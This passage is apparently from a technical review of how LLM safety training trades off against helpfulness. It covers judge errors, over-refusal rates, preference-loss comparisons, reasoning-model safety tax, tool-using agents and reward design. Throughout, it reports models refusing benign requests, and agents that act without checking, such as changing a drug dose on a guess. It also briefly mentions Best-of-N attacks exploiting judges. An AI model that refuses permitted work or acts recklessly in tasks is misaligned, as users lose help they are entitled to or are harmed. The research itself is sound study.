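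h · p + f · (1 − p).

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, gives realistic values for h and f. Its judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe answers and 43 of 314 safe ones, so h is 98.4% and f is 13.7%. If two models truly gave unsafe answers 3% and 11% of the time, this judge would report about 16% and 23%. The ranking would be correct, but the safer model's reported rate would be about five times its true rate.

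The order can reverse if h or f differs between the models, as it did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Preference training makes such differences likely because it changes how a model refuses. A classifier may flag a refusal that explains why a bomb is dangerous but not a bare "Sorry, I can't help".

Researchers can correct for a judge's known errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are unsafe. In the SARSteer sample, the judge flagged 45.2% of answers with a precision of 81.0%, so the corrected rate is 36.6%. This correction removes false alarms but ignores unsafe answers the judge missed. Dividing by h, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, accounts for those and gives 37.2%, which matches the share of answers that human annotators found unsafe.

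Correcting for the judge's errors can greatly change an attack's measured success rate when the attack exploits those errors. Best-of-N, for instance, keeps varying a prompt until the judge flags an answer as harmful, so its successes also include the judge's false positives. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

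For the same study, people labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had marked as harmful. The reported counts, 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, would mean that people agreed with the judge on only 22% of them, though the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. On a balanced subset, four other automatic judges did little better than guessing. These results show that judges are unreliable on difficult cases, but they overstate how unreliable judges are on ordinary safety tests, because the sample left out every answer that the first judge had marked as safe, including the obvious refusals.

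Using more judges has limited benefit. On some kinds of request, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports low agreement among seven safety judges, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Judges that look for compliance differed systematically from those that check a list of hazards, so the result of a majority vote depends on how many of each kind are on the panel.

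Partial compliance is hard to label, even for people. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers agreed on final labels for 240 answers and classed 108 of them as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched their labels 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. The researchers chose many of the answers because automatic judges disagreed on them, so these figures too describe hard cases.

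### Refusals are easier to score than harm

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models with two judges. Across models and tests, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On a hate-speech test, both judges put Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal near 8.7%, but one put its harmful compliance at 1.12% and the other at 0.11%. A small difference in over-refusal between two training methods is therefore more believable than an equally small difference in harmlessness, provided the denominators match. Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have divided their XSTest over-refusal counts by all 450 prompts rather than the 250 safe ones, since 4.22% is 19 out of 450 but not a whole number out of 250. This would make over-refusal look lower than in other studies.

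Researchers also disagree about whether over-refusal is related to harmful compliance. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal in 32 models from 2024 and earlier. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). The studies differ partly because they measured different things. Cui and colleagues measured safety as the share of harmful prompts that a model refused, so both of their measures rise if a model simply refuses more. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, which a model can avoid by answering carefully. Al Hasan and Biswas also included extreme cases such as Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model that refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's benign prompts but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

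A refusal rate alone therefore does not measure safety, even in much stronger models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, most of them at the frontier in May 2026, matched biology prompts that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 separated dangerous from benign prompts best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Nine of 18 frontier models often hedged and then helped with the most dangerous prompts, which a count of refusals misses.

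*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives another example of over-refusal that ordinary benchmarks miss. Two defences against attacks kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and programming questions but raised them by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest.

Fewer refusals do not guarantee better answers. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), changing the source of the preference labels lowered refusals of benign prompts from 45.6% to 40.5%, while refusals of toxic prompts stayed at about 85%. But the share of answers to benign prompts that hit the 200-token limit rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, so the extra answers may have been incomplete.

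### What a trade-off claim needs

A claim that one loss trades safety against helpfulness better than another needs at least these measurements, for both methods and for the model they started from:

1. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests, from two scorers that work differently. Neither should have labelled the training data or served as a reward. People should check a sample that includes answers the scorers passed as well as answers they flagged.
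2. Full and partial refusals of benign prompts that look harmful, reported separately.
3. The quality of answers to ordinary requests, with the refusal rate on the same prompts and both raw and length-controlled win rates.
4. The number of prompts and the variation between training runs, so that readers can tell a real difference from noise.

A study that also scores helpfulness on harmful requests has to specify whether a harmful answer can count as helpful. If harmful answers can't, averaging the helpfulness and safety scores counts safety twice.

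An average misleads even when the two measures are cleanly separated. On XSTest, the mean of the harmless ratio and the share of safe prompts answered without refusal is 93.8 for SafeDPO, 91.8 for SACPO and 91.7 for P-SACPO. SafeDPO scores slightly higher because it makes no harmful errors on this test, but it unnecessarily refuses five to ten times as many prompts as the other two. If safety has a weight of 40% instead of 50%, P-SACPO comes first. SACPO does not come first at any weight, although no other method in the table beats it on both measures. Youden's J, which Weidener and colleagues use to measure how well a model separates dangerous from benign prompts, also weights the two kinds of error equally.

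How much weight to give unnecessary refusals relative to harmful answers depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests that sound dangerous, 100 of them actually dangerous, and that the XSTest rates carry over. SafeDPO would wrongly refuse about 1,228 requests and give no harmful answers. SACPO would wrongly refuse about 238 and give 14 harmful answers. SafeDPO would therefore make about 70 more unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are bomb instructions, but probably isn't if they are mild insults.

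## How large the trade-off is, and whether it can be avoided

Safety training can make a model less useful in three ways. The model may withhold harmful content that a user asks for, such as a bomb recipe, which is the purpose of the training. It may mistakenly refuse a benign request, such as one to explain how to kill a Python process. It may also lose general ability, for instance in mathematics, a side effect that doesn't improve safety. A single helpfulness score can combine all three effects.

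Papers that introduce a new loss usually compare it with older ones run at default settings, which makes the new one look better than it is. Studies that compare existing methods, or that change only the data, give a more reliable estimate of how large each trade-off is.

### Four methods trained on the same data

Janiak and colleagues trained the original Llama 7B (2023) with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. ORPO combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model. The training data combined general instructions with about 10,800 mixed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2 (2024), but without PPO. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, on two sets of prompts that differ from the training data.

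| Training | Llama, BeaverTails | Llama, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | – | – |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

Before preference training, the Llama model answered 58.1% and 91.3% of these requests harmfully. All four methods lowered these rates, but their ranking depended on the model. DPO was much safer than KTO on Llama and much less safe on Qwen2, so a comparison on one model can't show that a loss is safer in general.

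The Llama results also show that two equally safe models can differ greatly in how much they withhold. On DataAdvisor, DPO and PPO both complied with about 2% of harmful requests. The judge rated DPO's responses at least as good as a reference answer at explaining the consequences and offering constructive guidance 75% of the time, compared with 33% for PPO. The extra guidance made DPO's answers longer, even on ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, they were at least as concise as the reference only 26% of the time, compared with 56% for PPO.

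Refusals of benign requests stayed rare. On three sets of general instructions, the Llama models trained with DPO, KTO and ORPO refused at most 2.2% of prompts, and the PPO model at most 5.2%. This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because few of these prompts sound dangerous. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, also disagreed with the other two about these refusals about half the time, though GPT-4o matched the main judge's labels at least 98.8% of the time.

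When training with PPO, Janiak and colleagues adjusted the drift penalty to keep the KL divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. In this experiment, a developer could therefore limit over-refusal by limiting drift. The researchers tuned no other setting, so PPO's low refusal rate partly reflects this extra tuning.

### Eleven losses on Falcon 11B

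General ability needs to be tested separately from safety. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B, a 2024 model, with eleven preference losses. All the runs used the same 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response marked as preferred. Llama Guard 3 checked the answers to about 45,000 dangerous prompts, more than half of which included an added attack. The combined safety score rose from 57.64% to as much as 99.90%.

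The table shows four of the losses. Robust DPO allows for some of the labels being wrong, and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) adds a separate term for each response. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. The last column is the simple average of the scores on IFEval and five tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Training | Safe answers, no attack | Attack success | IFEval | Six-test average |
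|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| NCA | 98.0% | 3.5% | 37.1% | 30.2% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 1.0% | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Robust DPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 38.7% | 29.9% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

Alami and colleagues conclude that safety came with a loss of general ability, particularly in mathematics, but the mathematics scores are too low to show much. Falcon solved only 1.2% of the problems before safety training, so its score could hardly fall, and the trained models scored between 0% and 1.5%. Elsewhere, they write that the trained models kept their general performance, which fits the average scores better.

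The clearest drop is in instruction following, where IPO's score fell by 11 points while robust DPO reached the same level of safety with no drop. Both used the same model and preference pairs, so the choice of loss function made a real difference to general ability, although each result comes from a single training run. The study did not test over-refusal.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

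Losses are much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain has long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. The reasoning score averages three tests of mathematics and science, and the harmful share comes from BeaverTails prompts.

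| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal reversed this almost completely but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before that training. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but it also reduced harmful answers much less.

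Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their own results counts against this. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful responses rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model became no safer, so the lower accuracy can't have been a trade-off for safety. It looks more like ordinary damage from fine-tuning on unsuitable text.

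Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that explanation directly. They had the model they were about to train, the smaller s1.1-7B, restate the safety examples in its own words. They then filtered out failed rewrites and trained the model on the rest with the same loss and settings. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

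| Safety data | Reasoning, original → rewritten | Safe answers, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% → 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% → 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% → 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered about 77% of the lost reasoning score for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, with little or no loss of safety. The likely reason is that text unlike the model's own requires larger changes to its weights, which is how the developers of Bilibili's Index explained the damage done by human-written refusals. For DirectRefusal, rewriting also replaced one fixed chain of thought with varied ones, and the original data may simply have taught the model to stop thinking. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce refusals, which suggests that five epochs on a full dataset is far more training than refusal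 requires.

These experiments used SFT, so they show how safety data can damage reasoning but not how much damage a pairwise loss would do. An audit of released models gives some evidence on DPO. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the published versions of OLMo 3 7B after each stage of training. The share of unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench prompts was 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of training in the chat version, and 8.9% and 7.6% in the reasoning version. The DPO stage itself made both versions less safe, which shows that it can undo some of the safety that SFT produced, but the audit doesn't show whether the loss or the preference pairs were responsible.

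Part of the conflict between reasoning and safety arises without any change to the weights. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, using the same weights. When Latif and colleagues switched the chain of thought on, the share of unsafe responses rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across the four model sizes they tested, though the rise for the largest model was not quite statistically significant.

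One experiment tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. The method makes random changes to the weights, keeps those that score well on both harmful and benign requests, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. So safety can improve with almost no loss of mathematical ability, at least when the improvement is moderate. However, the result comes from one training run, the same model provided the training reward and judged the results, and over-refusal was not tested.

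Papers define the safety tax differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as inevitable, with safety training always sacrificing general performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the measured drop in reasoning after safety training, so a model that shows no drop has no safety tax. The second definition is more useful because it lets experiments determine whether the tax can be avoided.

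### Safety and helpfulness in agents that use tools

In a chat, safety mostly means refusing harmful requests, but an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate one. Benjamin Plaut studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The paper is unusually informative because it compares many orders of training and does not promote a method of its own.

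The tasks come from ToolEmu, a set of 144 assignments in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, but afterwards it asked the user for the dose.

An evaluator model scores each completed attempt, or trajectory, from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut removed all mention of safety from the helpfulness instructions, because under the original version the evaluator largely judged whether the agent had completed the task safely. The attempt in which the agent guessed scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and the one in which it asked a question scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

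The experiment had four steps:

1. Plaut ran 27 language models on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 trajectories. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each one.
2. He formed preference pairs from trajectories on the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. There were separate sets of pairs for safety, for helpfulness and for the average of the two.
3. He trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, all from 2024, with plain DPO and low-rank adaptation. Each model trained on safety alone, helpfulness alone, one after the other in both orders, and the combined pairs. He used β values of 0.05 and 0.1 and three random seeds.
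4. He tested each model on the 72 tasks it had not trained on. A model trained on one evaluator's scores was always judged by the other, so it could not succeed merely by learning one evaluator's habits.

None of the models started out safe on these tasks, although their developers had trained them to be safe in chats. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. Safety training changed this substantially, and most of the change survived later training on helpfulness. Plaut measured the surviving share as

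(safety after S then H − safety after H alone) / (safety after S alone − safety after H alone),

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. If the three safety scores were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, in the order S then H, H alone and S alone, the surviving share would be 1.26/1.5, or 84%. The corresponding formula for helpfulness swaps the two goals.

| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
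|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% | −12% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |

On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted through later helpfulness training at both values of β, while later safety training erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain. The penalty on drift does not explain this difference, because both stages had the same penalty and the first stage moved the model much further. The helpfulness training may just have been weak, which Plaut has not ruled out.

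He then plotted the change in helpfulness against the change in safety for every trained model. The points fell close to one descending line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). The model trained on the combined pairs fell on the same line. This pattern is not built into the scores, since safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated across the original trajectories (R² = 0.01).

The tasks do not require a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. When Qwen 3 32B scored the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both received 2.60 for helpfulness, but GPT-5.1 received 2.51 for safety and GPT-4.1 only 1.77. An agent that used its tools to find a safe approach and then acted could score 3 on both. The training data contained trajectories that did well on both, but none of the trained models learned to behave that way.

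Plaut suggests that there may have been too little combined data, with 2,093 pairs from one evaluator and 3,580 from the other, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single goal. A second possible problem is that neither a total refusal nor a recklessly completed task could normally be the losing trajectory in a pair. The highest possible average score is 3, and the winner had to lead by at least 2, so the loser could average at most 1. In Plaut's list of typical scores, a total refusal gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5. A recklessly completed task gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5 or 2.

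The combined data therefore rarely compared a safe and helpful trajectory with a refusal or a reckless success, the two extremes of the trade-off. The rejected trajectories had mostly done badly on both safety and helpfulness. A reckless success with an average score of 2 could even be preferred over a failed attempt that scored 0 on both. Lowering the required lead to 1 point would add many of the missing comparisons and test more fairly whether DPO can avoid the trade-off.

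The study's other limits are its single benchmark with simulated tools, its small models and its use of plain DPO. Low-rank training is probably a lesser concern, since raising the rank from 16 to 64 gave much the same results. The experiment still shows that good examples in the data are not enough to avoid the trade-off.

### Rewarding safe partial help

Refusal training treats a dangerous request as a choice between answering and declining. Research since 2025 has increasingly looked for something in between, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes, by training models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. The largest published test comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5's safety training, which scores each answer by

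reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. An answer can earn the helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a clear reason for declining and useful alternatives. The safety score falls with the severity of the violation. Suppose that a complete set of harmful instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with good alternatives 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Reinforcement learning then favours the third answer, which training on refusals alone would give the model no reason to find.

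Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the version with the new safety training gave safe answers that scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. On ambiguous prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, the new version was both safer and slightly more helpful. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though its failures there tended to be less serious.

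Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, compared the two models' answers to prompts about illegal activity. They rated 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers safe and 90% of the new model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

OpenAI was testing its own method. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the automatic helpfulness scale, so part of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the scoring. Some of the improvement may also come from OpenAI's revised policy, which permits general information about wrongdoing that does not materially help anyone commit it. Even so, the human ratings make it hard to argue that a safe model has to withhold as much as one trained to refuse.

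Pairwise losses could train the same behaviour, but only if the pairs contain it. A DPO pair with a bare refusal and a harmful answer trains the model to prefer the refusal, but gives it no example of a response that is both safe and useful. Reinforcement learning can find such a response among the model's own samples, whereas DPO needs it in the training data. The response must be preferred over harmful answers in some pairs, so that the model learns to be safe, and over bare refusals in others, so that it learns to be useful.

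Pairs of the second kind consist of two refusals, so they bring back the risk of likelihood displacement. Adding a likelihood term on the winner or filtering out similar pairs would be a sensible precaution. A developer also shouldn't sample the labels randomly from the product reward. In the example, the bare refusal's reward is only 0.1 higher than the harmful answer's, so it would win only 52% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The developer should either always label the response with the higher reward as the winner or add a safety margin for mixed pairs.

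### Is the conflict in the requests, the data or the loss?

Some of the conflict is inherent in what users ask for. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A professional preparing a firework display and someone building a bomb need the same figures. OpenAI's o3 supplied them when the question sounded technical and refused when slightly different wording made it sound malicious. GPT-5 gave a reasonable answer, referring the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, but it withheld the figures the professional needs. No loss function can fix this while the model has no information about who is asking. Huang, Lin and colleagues make a related argument for MORA, that a purely harmful prompt limits how helpful a safe answer can be.

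This explains why some loss of helpfulness remains, but not why it is as large as many studies report. If the requests alone determined the loss, equally safe models would withhold the same amount of help, but the OpenAI experiment and the comparison of DPO with PPO on Llama both found large differences. It also doesn't explain why a model gets worse at mathematics, since solving an equation never conflicts with refusing a dangerous request.

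The data is a better explanation for lost general ability. Xie and colleagues kept the loss, the prompts and the meaning of the answers, changed only the wording, and recovered up to three-quarters of the lost reasoning score. The LIMO result, where safety training reduced ability without improving safety, also supports this explanation. But the model trained on rewritten data still scored 9 to 16 points below its starting level, so wording explains only part of the decline. The choice of comparisons also matters. Plaut's agents show that the right responses can be present in a dataset without affecting the outcome if they are never paired with the right alternatives.

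The evidence that the choice of loss affects the trade-off comes mainly from Falcon, where IPO and robust DPO were trained on identical pairs and became equally safe, but only IPO lost 11 points in instruction following. The Suan and BSO papers also report better balances than DPO or SafeDPO, though their own methods received more tuning than the others. However, Janiak and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO and KTO reversed between two models. The largest drops in reasoning ability also came from SFT, which has no rejected response, margin or β. A badly chosen preference loss can evidently worsen the trade-off, but the trade-off can also occur without a preference loss.

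OpenAI's result does not show that the loss itself made the difference. The two versions of its model had different training objectives, but the main change was in which answers counted as good, which in a pairwise method depends on the labels and candidate responses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this kind of evidence, concludes that it justifies measuring safety and usefulness together but not assuming that one must fall when the other rises. To separate the effects of data and loss, an experiment would need to train several losses on several datasets, compare the runs at equal drift from the reference model, and report withheld answers, benign refusals and general ability separately.
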